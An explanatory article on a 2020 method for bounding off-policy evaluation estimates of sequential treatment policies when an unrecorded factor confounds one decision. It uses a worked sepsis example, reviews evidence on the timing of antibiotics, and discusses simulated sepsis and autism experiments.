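# Off-policy evaluation under unobserved confounding: the 2020 method of Namkoong, Keramati, Yadlowsky and Brunskill

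## Judging a new treatment policy from old medical records

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well a new rule for making decisions would perform, using records of decisions made under another rule. It is useful when a live trial would be dangerous or expensive. Before using a computer's treatment plan, for example, a hospital would like to know whether it would keep more patients alive. The estimate can be wrong if the doctors in the records acted on facts that nobody wrote down. In 2020, Hongseok Namkoong of Columbia Business School and Ramtin Keramati, Steve Yadlowsky and Emma Brunskill of Stanford presented a way to calculate how wrong it could be at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Their paper, *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, derives worst-case bounds on a new rule's performance, assuming that unrecorded facts directly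 affected only one decision in a sequence and that their influence on it was below a chosen limit, written Γ.

The problem belongs to Brunskill's field, reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies programs that learn from the results of their own choices. Brunskill writes on her research page, under the heading "Robust Decisions from Historical Data", that many schools and hospitals cannot experiment freely but hold large stores of past decisions and their outcomes. One of her early examples is Refraction, an educational game about fractions. She and her colleagues used data from 11,000 learners to pick a new policy for adapting the game, estimated that it would raise engagement by 30%, and later confirmed the gain with 2,000 more learners. The page also describes work with Miguel Hernán at Harvard on choosing HIV treatments from historical data. She names electronic medical records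 as a source for better personalised treatment in the abstract of a talk at MIT, *Towards Better Reinforcement Learning for High Stakes Domains*. Medicine rarely allows a follow-up test as easy as the one for Refraction, so the accuracy of the first estimate matters much more.

### Reweighting the recorded cases

The behaviour policy is the rule behind the recorded decisions, and the evaluation policy is the new rule under consideration. Each policy gives the probability of every available action, given a patient's history so far. In a hospital, the behaviour policy is usually unknown because it is whatever the doctors on duty did, so an analyst has to estimate from the records how often they chose each treatment for each kind of patient. The policy value is the expected total reward if every decision followed the policy. If the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the policy value is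 the survival rate.

Namkoong and colleagues frame the problem using potential outcomes. Each patient has one outcome for every possible course of treatment, such as survival with immediate antibiotics and death without them. The records contain only the outcome of the course the patient received. The other outcomes are counterfactual, and estimating a policy's value means inferring them from other patients' records.

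Importance sampling does this by giving each recorded case a weight:

V = E[ Y × ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T ], where ρ_t = π̄(A_t | H_t) ÷ π(A_t | H_t)

V is the value of the evaluation policy and Y is the total reward in a recorded case. T is the number of decisions, A_t is the doctor's action at decision t, and H_t is the recorded history up to that point. The behaviour policy is π, the evaluation policy is π̄, and E is the average over cases under the behaviour policy. Suppose doctors gave antibiotics to half of all patients with a certain history and the new policy would give them to everyone. A treated patient then has a weight of 1 ÷ ½ = 2, to represent one untreated patient as well, and an untreated patient has a weight of 0. With five such decisions in a row, only one patient in 32 matches the new policy throughout, and that patient counts 32 times. Estimates that rely on so few cases vary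 widely between datasets, and Brunskill says people often overlook this weighting method because of its high variance.

The formula needs two assumptions. Overlap requires that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the evaluation policy would take in the same circumstances. If doctors always gave antibiotics to patients in shock, for example, reweighting their records could not show how a policy of withholding them would perform. Sequential ignorability requires that, given the recorded history, each decision is independent of the outcomes that would have followed every possible course of action. The evaluation policy meets this requirement because it uses only recorded facts, but the behaviour policy may not, because doctors may have acted on unrecorded facts that also affect the outcome.

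A single decision is enough to see where ignorability enters. Write h for a recorded history, P(h) for its frequency, and Y(a) for the outcome under action a. The weighted average is

Σ_h P(h) Σ_a π(a | h) × [π̄(a | h) ÷ π(a | h)] × E[Y(a) | h, A = a]

and the behaviour policy's probabilities cancel, which leaves

Σ_h P(h) Σ_a π̄(a | h) × E[Y(a) | h, A = a].

The true policy value has the same form, except that its last term is E[Y(a) | h], the average outcome of action a among *all* patients with history h. The data provide this average only for patients who received a. Ignorability makes the two averages equal. An analyst can find gaps in overlap by counting cases, but counting can't reveal a failure of ignorability, because that would require knowing how patients who didn't receive a would have fared with it. Namkoong and colleagues note that researchers often rely on ignorability without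 stating it.

### An undiagnosed illness in 1,200 records

In an imaginary hospital, 1,200 patients have sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure that follows infection. Half of them also have undiagnosed heart failure. Whatever the treatment, 90% of the patients without heart failure survive and 50% of those with it do, so antibiotics make no difference to survival. Doctors give antibiotics promptly to two thirds of the patients without heart failure but to only one third of those with it, perhaps because breathlessness from a weak heart hides the signs of infection.

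| | Prompt antibiotics | No prompt antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| No heart failure | 400 patients, 360 survive | 200 patients, 180 survive |
| Undiagnosed heart failure | 200 patients, 100 survive | 400 patients, 200 survive |
| What the records show | 600 patients, 460 survive (76.7%) | 600 patients, 380 survive (63.3%) |

The true survival rate is 70% under either policy, but the records show a gap of more than 13 percentage points in favour of prompt treatment.

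Importance sampling does not close the gap, because here it only reproduces the raw percentages. Heart failure is absent from the records, so all 1,200 patients look alike and the estimated chance of prompt antibiotics is one half for each. To evaluate the policy "always treat promptly", the analyst gives the 600 treated patients a weight of 2 and the rest a weight of 0, and gets 2 × 460 ÷ 1,200 = 76.7%. For "never treat promptly", the analyst reverses the weights and gets 2 × 380 ÷ 1,200 = 63.3%.

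Data from a larger hospital would make the analyst more certain of the wrong number without correcting it. With 600 promptly treated patients, the margin of sampling error around 76.7% is about 3.4 percentage points either way. With 600,000, it is about a tenth of a point.

The estimate would be correct if the records also showed who had heart failure. The analyst would then weight each promptly treated patient by 1.5 in the healthier group (1 ÷ ⅔) and by 3 in the sicker group (1 ÷ ⅓). The estimate would become (360 × 1.5 + 100 × 3) ÷ 1,200, which is exactly 70%. The arithmetic of importance sampling was sound, but the records left out heart failure, which had influenced the doctors' decisions whether or not they realized it. An unrecorded factor that affects both the decision and the outcome is called an unobserved confounder.

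### What hospital records leave out

Real records omit much of this information. Namkoong and colleagues point out that what clinicians learn by looking at patients and talking to them typically goes unrecorded. Clinicians also use rules of thumb that are hard to quantify. People who arrive at an emergency department often have no earlier record in that hospital's system, so later analyses lack their medical history. Other illnesses that complicate sepsis also frequently go unrecorded. The paper cites A. J. Brent's *Meta-analysis of time to antimicrobial therapy in sepsis: Confounding as well as bias* (2017) on the importance of those illnesses. In an earlier preprint, Namkoong and colleagues wrote that studies of past decisions "almost always" violate sequential ignorability when the behaviour policy is unknown. They changed this to "often" in the published version, which is easier to defend.

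Namkoong and colleagues' main medical example is the first decision about antibiotics in sepsis. An emergency physician told them privately that unrecorded factors often influence both this decision and how the patient fares. For example, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the antibiotics. The researchers therefore compare two automated policies that differ only in whether they give antibiotics at the start. They assume that the care team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements, so unrecorded factors influence only the first treatment decision.

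One physician's private remark is weak evidence, but others who study sepsis share the worry. The Japanese study *Implementation of earlier antibiotic administration in patients with severe sepsis* lists among its limitations that the start of antibiotics may depend on unknown factors that are hard to quantify. It adds that doctors may have hurried antibiotics mainly to patients who were already beyond saving, which would push the error in the opposite direction. If the two treatment rates in the imaginary hospital were swapped, so that sicker patients got prompt antibiotics more often, the records would show 63.3% survival with prompt antibiotics and 76.7% without. In *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) used simulations to study the danger that a treatment doctors favour for sicker patients will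 look useless or even harmful. Knowing that a confounder exists is therefore not enough to correct an estimate, even roughly, because the correction could go in either direction.

### Does an hour's delay cost lives?

Namkoong and colleagues bring up antibiotic timing partly because the medical argument about it rests largely on observational data. One study they cite, *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017), analysed 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals in New York State. After adjustment for age, other illnesses, severity and further recorded factors, each additional hour before antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of death in hospital (95% confidence interval 3% to 6%). Patients who waited between three and twelve hours had 14% higher odds than those treated sooner. Sterling and colleagues pooled 11 observational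 studies in 2015 and found a similar figure, 16%, but their confidence interval included no effect. The New York study's much larger sample gave a narrower interval, which reduces the uncertainty due to chance but not any bias from confounding.

Seymour and colleagues acknowledge that confounding may have biased their results, and they calculated how strong it would have to be to explain away the link between death and slow completion of the whole first package of care (blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics). A hidden factor would have to be at least twice as common among patients who got the package an hour later and multiply the odds of death by more than 1.35. Many illnesses could raise the odds of death that much, but a doubling in frequency is a lot to expect from a difference of one hour. The imaginary heart failure would meet both conditions, since it is twice as common among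 patients not treated promptly and raises the odds of death ninefold, but nothing in the New York data suggests a factor of that size. *Recorded* heart failure was almost equally common in patients who got the package within three hours (20.4%) and those who did not (20.6%), which is mildly reassuring about diagnosed cases but has little bearing on undiagnosed ones.

Later observational studies make the size of the effect seem less certain. In *Risk of Misleading Conclusions in Observational Studies of Time-to-Antibiotics and Mortality*, Pak, Young and colleagues (2023) analyzed 104,248 adults with suspected infection in several ways, by changing which covariates they adjusted for, how long a delay they allowed, and whether they separated patients by severity. The association changed in size, statistical significance and even direction. In their fullest model, among patients treated within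 six hours, each hour of delay was associated with 7% higher odds of death in septic shock, the form of sepsis in which the circulation fails. They found no clear association in sepsis without shock or in suspected infection alone. *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock*, a 2026 cohort study of 15,317 patients, reported mortality of 35.9% with antibiotics within an hour and 47.4% with later treatment. After adjustment for severity and other covariates, the hazard of death was only about 6% lower in the early group. Raw percentages and hazards can't be compared exactly, but most of the apparent advantage seems to have come from differences between the patients treated early and those treated later, and the adjustment could account only for differences that were recorded.

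Randomised trials avoid the problem because they assign early treatment by chance, so undiagnosed heart failure can't influence who gets it. The best known is the Dutch PHANTASi trial. According to *Towards Understanding the Effective Use of Antibiotics for Sepsis*, a later analysis of its data, the investigators randomised 2,672 patients with suspected sepsis to receive antibiotics in the ambulance or after arrival at the emergency department. The ambulance group got them a median of 96 minutes earlier. *Prehospital Administration of Antibiotics for Patients with Suspected Severe Infection* (El-Menyar, Al-Hassani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed PHANTASi, two smaller trials and eight observational studies. None of the trials found a statistically significant reduction in deaths. Pooling the two that reported short-term mortality gave a risk ratio of 0.96 (interval 0.74 to 1.23). For adults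 with sepsis or septic shock, pooling seven mostly observational studies gave 0.82 (0.69 to 0.99).

The results of 0.96 and 0.82 are compatible, because the interval from the trials, 0.74 to 1.23, includes 0.82. The gap between them therefore can't be taken as the size of the confounding. El-Menyar and colleagues offer confounding as one possible explanation, alongside differences in patient selection, severity and ambulance systems. They also note that PHANTASi enrolled people with suspected infection rather than confirmed sepsis, and Pak and colleagues found no association in patients with suspected infection alone, even in observational data. At Seymour and colleagues' rate of 4% an hour, a head start of 96 minutes would lower the odds of death by only about 6%. The trials' interval is too wide to distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

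Newer trials combine several measures to speed up care. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guideline (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), describes one with 872 patients in which a one-hour treatment bundle brought antibiotics forward by 73 minutes. The estimated mortality ratio was 0.81, but the interval ran from 0.48 to 1.39. In SCREEN, a trial with 60,055 patients, hospitals introduced electronic alerts together with staff training and feedback, and mortality fell by about 15% in relative terms. The fall covered patients with and without sepsis, so it is hard to attribute to earlier antibiotics. In a smaller trial, a warning flag in the record and an alert to the emergency pharmacist cut the median wait for antimicrobials from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital.

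Doctors have to act in the meantime. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend giving antimicrobials immediately, ideally within an hour of recognition, for septic shock and for probable or definite sepsis. For possible sepsis without shock, they suggest a rapid investigation first, then antimicrobials within three hours if the concern persists. The guideline panel rates the certainty of the evidence for each time limit as very low.

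## The worst-case bound when one decision is confounded

Namkoong and colleagues work out the lowest and highest policy values consistent with both the records and the assumed limit Γ, without trying to recover what the doctors knew.

### What Γ measures

Take two patients with the same recorded history h, and write u and u′ for the unrecorded facts about each. For any two actions a and a′, compare the odds of a against a′ for one patient with the same odds for the other. Γ is the largest value that this odds ratio can take:

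[π(a | h, u) ÷ π(a′ | h, u)] ÷ [π(a | h, u′) ÷ π(a′ | h, u′)] ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, the unrecorded facts have no influence on the decision. In the imaginary hospital, the odds of prompt antibiotics are 2 for patients without heart failure and ½ for those with it, so Γ is 4. When there are only two actions, the assumption is equivalent to a logistic regression with one variable missing from the data:

log odds of action 1 = c(h) + log(Γ) × b(u), with b(u) between 0 and 1

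For the hospital, c is log ½, and b is 0 for patients with heart failure and 1 for the rest.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed this model for a single choice between two actions, and Namkoong and colleagues extended it to several actions and to sequences of decisions. The model is still in use. *Exact, Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies of Contingency Tables* (2025) starts from the same inequality, with log Γ as the coefficient of the hidden variable. *Bounds on the conditional and average treatment effect with unobserved confounding factors* (Yadlowsky, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) traces the general idea to Cornfield's work on smoking in the 1950s. Cornfield and his co-authors calculated that a hidden hormone could explain the link between smoking and lung cancer only if it made people nine times as likely to smoke, which was considered implausible.

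Γ limits the hidden factor's influence on the decision but not on the outcome, so the worst case includes a factor that determines in advance which patients survive.

Γ is easy to confuse with the parameter of the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006. That model compares the odds of treatment given the hidden factor with the odds given the record alone. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes its limit as Λ. In the hospital, the odds given the record alone are even, and heart failure or its absence moves them to ½ or 2, so Λ is 2 although Γ is 4. In general, Γ is at least Λ and at most Λ². *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) uses the marginal model but calls its parameter Γ, so numbers from different papers can be compared only after checking the definition.

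### The naive bound

One-decision confounding means that a hidden factor directly affects the decision at one known step, t*, and no other. The factor may still affect later decisions indirectly, through the recorded consequences of the doctors' decision at t*. A later section discusses whether this assumption is realistic.

If the records included the hidden factor, an analyst would weight each case using π(a | h, u) instead of π(a | h). The limit on the odds ratio implies that π(a | h, u) is at most Γ × π(a | h), so the correct weight is at least the usual weight divided by Γ. Dividing every positive reward by Γ and multiplying every negative one by Γ therefore gives a lower bound on the policy value. Doing the opposite gives an upper bound.

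For "always treat promptly" at Γ = 4, the naive lower bound is 76.7% ÷ 4, or 19.2%, and the upper bound is 307%. These bounds are so loose for two reasons. The calculation allows the doctors' true probability of treating a patient to be 4 × ½ = 2, which is impossible. The lower bound also divides every weight by 4, so the 600 treated patients, who should represent 1,200 people, represent only 300, and even their own recorded survival is discounted.

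### Bounding only the missing outcomes

The better bound uses the recorded outcomes unchanged. Among patients with history h at step t*, a share π(a | h) received action a, and their outcomes are recorded. The analyst has to guess only how the other patients would have fared with a.

Write w for everything that would happen to a patient under every possible course of treatment, and let L(w) be the frequency of w among patients who received some other action, divided by its frequency among those who received a. An analyst who knew L could reweight the patients who received a so that they matched the others exactly. L is unknown, but Namkoong and colleagues use a result from the 2018 paper to limit how much it varies:

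L(w) ≤ Γ × L(w′) for any w and w′

This follows from Bayes' rule. L(w) is proportional to the odds that a patient of type w received the other action rather than a, and the hidden factor can change those odds by at most a factor of Γ. In the hospital, 76.7% of the promptly treated patients survived, and 63.3% of the others would have survived with prompt treatment. L is 63.3 ÷ 76.7 = 0.83 for patients who would survive and 36.7 ÷ 23.3 = 1.57 for those who would die. The second ratio is 1.90 times the first, within the limit of 4.

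The next step is to find the L that makes the missing outcomes as bad as possible. Let R be the patient's reward multiplied by the importance weights of all decisions after t*. (If t* is the last decision, R is simply Y.) The worst case is

η(h; a) = the minimum over L of E[ L × R | h, A = a ]

where L must be non-negative, average 1, and obey the inequality above. With continuous outcomes this is a search over infinitely many dimensions. Namkoong and colleagues therefore turn to the dual problem, which replaces the requirement that L average 1 with a price μ for breaking it:

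maximum over μ of the minimum over L of { E[ L × (R − μ) | h, A = a ] + μ }

For any given μ, the worst L is now obvious. It gives some weight c to patients whose R is at least μ, and Γ times that weight to patients whose R is lower. Write z₊ for the size of a number z if it is positive and z₋ for its size if it is negative, with 0 otherwise. The expression becomes

c × E[ (R − μ)₊ − Γ(R − μ)₋ | h, A = a ] + μ

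If this expectation is negative, raising c lowers the total without limit. Otherwise, the minimum is μ, reached at c = 0. The solution is therefore the largest μ for which the expectation is not negative, which is where it equals zero.

That point is also the answer to a regression problem. It minimises the average of the loss

½(Γz₋² + z₊²), where z = R − f(h)

over all functions f of the recorded history. With Γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares, and the best f is the mean. A larger Γ makes it costlier to predict too high than too low, which pulls the prediction down. Namkoong and colleagues call the minimiser κ(h; a). An analyst can fit it with standard regression methods by swapping in this loss, using the patients who received a and weighting each by 1 ÷ π(a | h).

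The lower bound on the policy value then has two parts:

E[ ρ₁ × … × ρ_{t*−1} × Σ_a π̄(a | H) × (1 − π(a | H)) × κ(H; a) ] + E[ π(A | H) × Y × ρ₁ × … × ρ_T ]

H and A are the history and action at step t*. The second part contains the recorded outcomes. The factor π(A | H) cancels the denominator of the weight at t*, so at that step each patient's outcome represents only that patient, not patients who received a different action. The first part uses κ for those other patients. For an upper bound, the analyst reverses the sign of the rewards, computes the lower bound and reverses the sign of the result.

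### The hospital again

With one decision and an outcome of 1 or 0, the regression has a simple solution. If a proportion p of the patients who received an action survived, then setting p(1 − κ) − Γ(1 − p)κ to zero gives

κ = p ÷ (p + Γ(1 − p))

For prompt antibiotics, p is 0.767, and at Γ = 4 κ is 0.451. Half of the patients received prompt antibiotics, so the lower bound for treating everyone promptly is ½ × 0.767 + ½ × 0.451 = 0.609. For the upper bound, replace Γ in the formula with 1 ÷ Γ. The bounds on survival for several values of Γ are:

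| Γ | Prompt antibiotics for all | Prompt antibiotics for none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| 1.5 | 72.7% to 79.9% | 58.4% to 67.7% |
| 1.9 | 70.0% to 81.4% | 55.5% to 70.0% |
| 4 | 60.9% to 84.8% | 46.7% to 75.3% |

The bounds account only for hidden factors up to the assumed strength, Γ. At Γ = 4, the true value for this hospital, the two ranges overlap widely, so the analyst can't claim any benefit from prompt treatment, which is correct because there is none. At Γ = 1.5, neither range contains the true survival rate of 70%, and the ranges don't overlap, so the analyst would report a benefit that doesn't exist.

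The ranges meet at Γ = 1.90. Namkoong and colleagues call such a value the design sensitivity, a term they take from Rosenbaum. It is the Γ at which the bounds stop supporting a conclusion, such as that one policy is better than another or that a policy is above a safety threshold. The naive bounds for the two policies meet at only 1.10, so under those bounds almost any hidden factor would have put the comparison in doubt.

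The value 1.90 is also the odds ratio between treatment and survival in the records (460 × 220 ÷ (140 × 380)), and the two are always equal for a single decision of this kind. A hidden factor that completely determined survival would need to influence the doctors only by a Γ of 1.90 to produce the whole apparent benefit. Heart failure needs a Γ of 4 to do the same because it predicts death imperfectly; half of the patients who have it survive.

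### Later decisions and the price of including them

Most treatment involves further decisions after the confounded one, and the patients' later care followed the behaviour policy, not the evaluation policy. The importance weights inside R correct for this difference. They are valid for decisions after t* because the records are assumed to explain each of those decisions well enough for ordinary reweighting.

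Namkoong and colleagues need only one regression per action at t*, because R already averages over the later actions as the evaluation policy would choose them. With eight possible treatments at each of five steps and confounding at the first step, that means eight regressions. Bounding the outcome of each possible sequence of later actions separately and then averaging the results would take 8⁵ = 32,768 regressions, most of them with hardly any patients. Early confounding also makes each regression easier, since there is less history to use as input.

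L compares kinds of patients, so it should depend only on what would happen to a patient under each course of treatment, not on which later treatments the doctors happened to pick. Namkoong and colleagues dropped that requirement to get a problem they could solve. This lets the minimum include versions of L that should be excluded, which can only lower it, so the bound stays valid but becomes looser than it has to be.

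Relaxing the problem can loosen the bound considerably. Suppose that everyone who got prompt antibiotics survived, that doctors then tossed a coin to decide whether to give an ineffective second treatment, and that the new policy would always give it. The coin makes R equal to 2 for half of these patients and 0 for the other half. A proper L can't depend on the coin, and all the treated patients survived, so η is 1, meaning the others would have survived too. The relaxed problem allows L to be larger for the patients with R = 0, which gives κ = 2 ÷ (1 + Γ), or 0.4 at Γ = 4. The method's lower bound on survival among the remaining patients would then be 40%.

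A conference reviewer of Namkoong and colleagues' paper asked how loose the bound was. The published version states that it is loose whenever the confounded decision is not the last, but does not give the size of the gap. Hess and colleagues list the method among those that do not give sharp bounds, meaning the tightest valid bounds. That is fair in general, but the bound is tight when the confounded decision is the last.

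The 2020 paper proves that its estimator is consistent, meaning that the fitted κ converges on the true κ as the number of records grows. The proof requires that κ is a linear function of the features the analyst has chosen, that the importance weights are bounded, and that the analyst has a consistent estimate of the behaviour policy, fitted on separate data. The theorem gives no rate of convergence and no confidence interval, and because it concerns κ rather than η, no amount of data removes the looseness. Another reviewer worried that applied researchers would avoid a method that relied on linearity. Namkoong and colleagues replied that the method also works with non-linear models, but the theorem does not cover those models.

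### Was the step incremental?

A third reviewer wondered whether the paper was an incremental addition to the 2018 paper by Yadlowsky and colleagues. The two papers share two authors, Yadlowsky and Namkoong, and much of the argument. The 2018 paper deals with a single choice between treatment and no treatment, and it already contains the limit on L, the dual argument, the asymmetric squared loss and the split between observed and unobserved outcomes. If the confounded decision is the last in the sequence, the regression in the 2020 paper reduces to the one in the 2018 paper.

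The earlier paper, by Yadlowsky and colleagues, goes further in some respects. They prove that their bound on the average outcome of each treatment is the tightest possible under the assumption. For the difference between two treatments, they prove this only when the potential outcomes are symmetric. They also construct an estimator, with confidence intervals, that tolerates moderate errors in the fitted regressions. Their result on average outcomes applies to the hospital because it has only one decision, so no method could narrow the range of 60.9% to 84.8% without further assumptions besides Γ = 4.

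The 2020 method is new in how it handles decisions made over time. With the 2018 method alone, a researcher would have to run a separate regression for every sequence of actions to evaluate a policy that starts with antibiotics and then adjusts fluids, drugs and ventilation as the patient responds. Averaging over later actions makes the problem manageable but loosens the bound. The mathematical step is modest, and the reviewer was right that most of the technique comes from the earlier paper, but without this step the method would not apply to the sequences of decisions that off-policy evaluation usually deals with.

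### Choosing a value for Γ

The same reviewer complained that the paper gives a different bound for each value of Γ and that Γ is hard to interpret, and asked whether Γ could be restated as something more standard, such as a quantity from information theory. Namkoong and colleagues instead consider Γ simple enough for people to argue about, and they advise analysts to consult the doctors who make the decisions.

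Clinicians can judge Γ more easily when the odds are converted to percentages. Suppose doctors promptly treat half of the patients with a given record, and a hidden factor divides those patients into two equal groups. A Γ of 4 then means that doctors promptly treat 67% of one group and 33% of the other. A Γ of 1.9 means 58% and 42%. A clinician can probably say whether a gap of 16 points between patients with identical records is believable. Still, doctors may not describe their own habits accurately, and they may find unrecorded rules of thumb just as hard to explain in an interview as to write down.

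Other researchers estimate the parameter from data by hiding each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the odds of treatment change. Jin and colleagues estimated Λ this way from the records of 3,826 American children, some of whom had attended Head Start, a preschool programme for low-income families. Hiding the child's gender gave a value of 1.49 and hiding family income gave 3.60, so they set Λ to 3.6. For a job-training programme with randomly assigned eligibility, they used the random assignment to get separate bounds on the effect, then chose the smallest Λ that made their own bounds about as cautious. This gave 2.5 or 4.5, depending on which of two goals the policy was meant to maximise.

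Medical data can give a far wider spread. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) applied the hiding procedure to records of right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a tube into the heart to measure pressures. Under the marginal model, hiding immunosuppression gave a value of 1.07, and hiding a measure of how well the lungs supply the blood with oxygen gave 35.6. The paper presents its results for values of 1.15, 1.2 and 1.5. Part of the spread comes from using the largest change in odds rather than the 95th percentile, which Jin and colleagues used, but whichever convention is used, we cannot tell which recorded variable the unrecorded one resembles.

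*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) states the assumption behind taking the maximum, which is that no hidden variable matters more than the strongest recorded one. This is plausible in a hospital that measures the most important variables, but the records can't confirm it. Jin and colleagues call the choice of Λ an "important yet unresolved issue" and recommend showing results for a range of values. For high-risk uses, Namkoong and colleagues want a limited live trial before anyone deploys the policy widely, even if its advantage holds at a large Γ.

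## What the simulations of sepsis and autism care showed

To check whether a bound works, researchers need to know the policy's true value, which they can't get from hospital records if nobody has followed the policy. In a simulator, they can run the policy on artificial patients and average the results. They also know the true Γ, because they choose how strongly a hidden factor influences the simulated doctors. Namkoong and colleagues tested their method on two simulated medical problems, one with up to five decisions and confounding at the first, and the other with two decisions and confounding at the second.

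### Simulated sepsis

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) introduced the sepsis simulator, which has 1,440 possible states. Each patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose), and some have diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. At every step the doctor can give or withhold antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation, for eight possible combinations. A patient goes home once all vital signs are normal and all treatment has stopped, for a reward of +1. A patient with three or more abnormal vital signs dies, for a reward of −1. Anyone still in hospital at the end scores 0.

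Oberst and Sontag had already used the simulator to show how badly off-policy evaluation can misjudge a policy. They generated records of 1,000 patients treated by near-perfect doctors, deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, and learned a policy from the remaining data. Importance sampling rated the learned policy above the doctors', but the learned policy did worse than the doctors on 1,000 new simulated patients. The doctors had used the deleted information at every step, so this test was harsher than one with confounding at only one decision.

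Namkoong and colleagues shortened the episodes from 20 steps to five and confined the hidden factor to the first decision about antibiotics. The simulator uses a random number at each step to determine how a patient's condition changes, and they arranged the outcomes so that a higher number always led to a better state. The sum of a patient's random numbers served as a hidden measure of health. Patients whose sum was above a threshold got antibiotics at the first step with probability √Γ ÷ (1 + √Γ), and the others with probability 1 ÷ (1 + √Γ). These probabilities are 59% and 41% when Γ = 2, and 69% and 31% when Γ = 5. As in the imaginary hospital, the patients who were likely to do well anyway got antibiotics more often.

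They compared three policies. One always starts with antibiotics, one never does, and the third is the best policy a program could compute with full access to the simulator. All three act optimally after the first step. The scores are low because many patients have died or are still in hospital after five steps. A near-optimal policy averages about 0.14, which means discharges outnumber deaths by roughly 14 per 100 patients. The policy that starts with antibiotics is almost as good as the optimal one, and both have higher true values than the policy that withholds antibiotics at the start.

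With a true Γ of 2, ordinary importance sampling ranked the policies correctly but exaggerated the benefit of antibiotics, putting the value of starting with them too high and the value of withholding them too low. Namkoong and colleagues calculated bounds at Γ = 2 using both their method and the naive one. Under their method, the lowest plausible value with antibiotics was above the highest plausible value without them, so an analyst could safely prefer antibiotics. The naive bounds were so wide that the two ranges overlapped.

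An analyst of real records would not know the true Γ, so the design sensitivity, the Γ at which the ranges meet, is more informative. When the true Γ was 5, the design sensitivity was 5.6 under the new method and 1.75 under the naive one. Both methods used the same data and assumed confounding at the first decision only, so the difference is due entirely to the looseness of the naive bound. An analyst relying on that bound would have had to give up a correct conclusion, because Γ was not known to be below 1.75. In a further run without hidden confounding, which Namkoong and colleagues describe in an appendix to the preprint, the design sensitivity was 1.7 under the new method and 1.23 under the naive one.

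The experiments show that the new method is much better than the naive bound, which is a weak baseline. Namkoong and colleagues also considered a bound by Zhang and Bareinboim that puts no limit on the hidden factor, but it required too much computation for problems of this size. The experiments therefore don't show how the new method would compare with a stronger alternative.

### Simulated autism care

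Between 25% and 30% of children with autism speak few or no words. *Communication Interventions for Minimally Verbal Children With Autism*, a 2014 trial by Connie Kasari and colleagues, randomly assigned 61 such children, aged 5 to 8, to therapy with or without a speech-generating device. After three months, the therapists adjusted the treatment, for example by adding sessions. Trials like this are few and small, so it would help to evaluate new treatment plans from existing records. In *Comparing dynamic treatment regimes using repeated-measures outcomes* (2016), Lu, Nahum-Shani and colleagues used data from the trial to illustrate how to compare treatment plans that change as a patient responds. Namkoong and colleagues adapted Lu and colleagues' simulator.

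In the autism simulation, each child starts at random with either language sessions or the device. At week 12, a clinician decides whether to add the device for children who began with sessions and have made slow progress. The outcome is the number of things the child says, averaged over measurements at weeks 0, 12, 24 and 36. Devices are scarce, and the clinician has some sense, from time spent with the child, of who would benefit most, but none of this is recorded. The children who get a device at week 12 therefore tend to be those it helps most, so estimates from the records overstate its effect on the average slow responder.

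The adaptive policy starts with sessions and adds the device for every slow responder. The alternative uses the device from the beginning. Only the adaptive policy needs a bound, because the children who started with the device were chosen at random and no hidden factor affected their later treatment.

Namkoong and colleagues first set up the simulation so that the adaptive policy was truly worse than using the device throughout. With a true Γ of 2, ordinary off-policy evaluation gave it the higher estimated value. The adaptive policy's lower bound at Γ = 2 fell below the value of using the device throughout, so an analyst who applied the bound would have withdrawn the claim that it was better. Hidden confounding did not reverse the ranking in any other reported test, so this is the only one in which the bound prevented a wrong choice.

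The preprint adds a second case, in which the adaptive policy was truly better and the true Γ was again 2. The new method supported that conclusion up to Γ = 4.2, while the naive bound was inconclusive. In a run without hidden confounding, the new method supported the same conclusion up to Γ = 2.78, and the naive bound did so up to Γ = 1.32.

| Comparison | True Γ | Design sensitivity, new method | Design sensitivity, naive bound |
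|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis: antibiotics first or not | 1 | 1.7 | 1.23 |
| Sepsis: antibiotics first or not | 5 | 5.6 | 1.75 |
| Autism: adaptive policy or device throughout | 1 | 2.78 | 1.32 |
| Autism: adaptive policy or device throughout | 2 | 4.2 | inconclusive |

In the autism simulation, the confounded decision comes last, so the bound is tight and the 2018 method of Yadlowsky and colleagues would give the same answer. The sepsis simulation is the real test of what was new in 2020, because four more decisions follow the confounded one. They make the bound looser, but it was still tight enough to be useful. The autism simulation has continuous measurements instead of a finite list of states, and Namkoong and colleagues fitted κ with a small neural network. The good results there are encouraging evidence for this kind of model, which their consistency theorem does not cover.

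### Why more confounding gave a higher score

The sepsis conclusion looked much more robust in the confounded data, where its design sensitivity was 5.6, than in the clean data, where it was 1.7. The comparison suggests that hidden good health made the patients who got antibiotics look better, which widened the recorded gap between the policies, so a larger Γ was needed to close it. The autism figures rose in the same way, from 2.78 to 4.2, but those two runs are directly comparable only if the device was equally effective in both.

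Design sensitivity measures how large the recorded advantage is, and part of that advantage may come from the confounding the analyst is worried about. The figure of 5.6 was rightly reassuring because it exceeded the true Γ of 5. In the imaginary hospital, the design sensitivity was 1.90, the true Γ was 4, and none of the apparent benefit was real. An analyst with only the records could not have told these cases apart. A high design sensitivity is reassuring only if there are other reasons to think the hidden factor is weaker than that figure implies.

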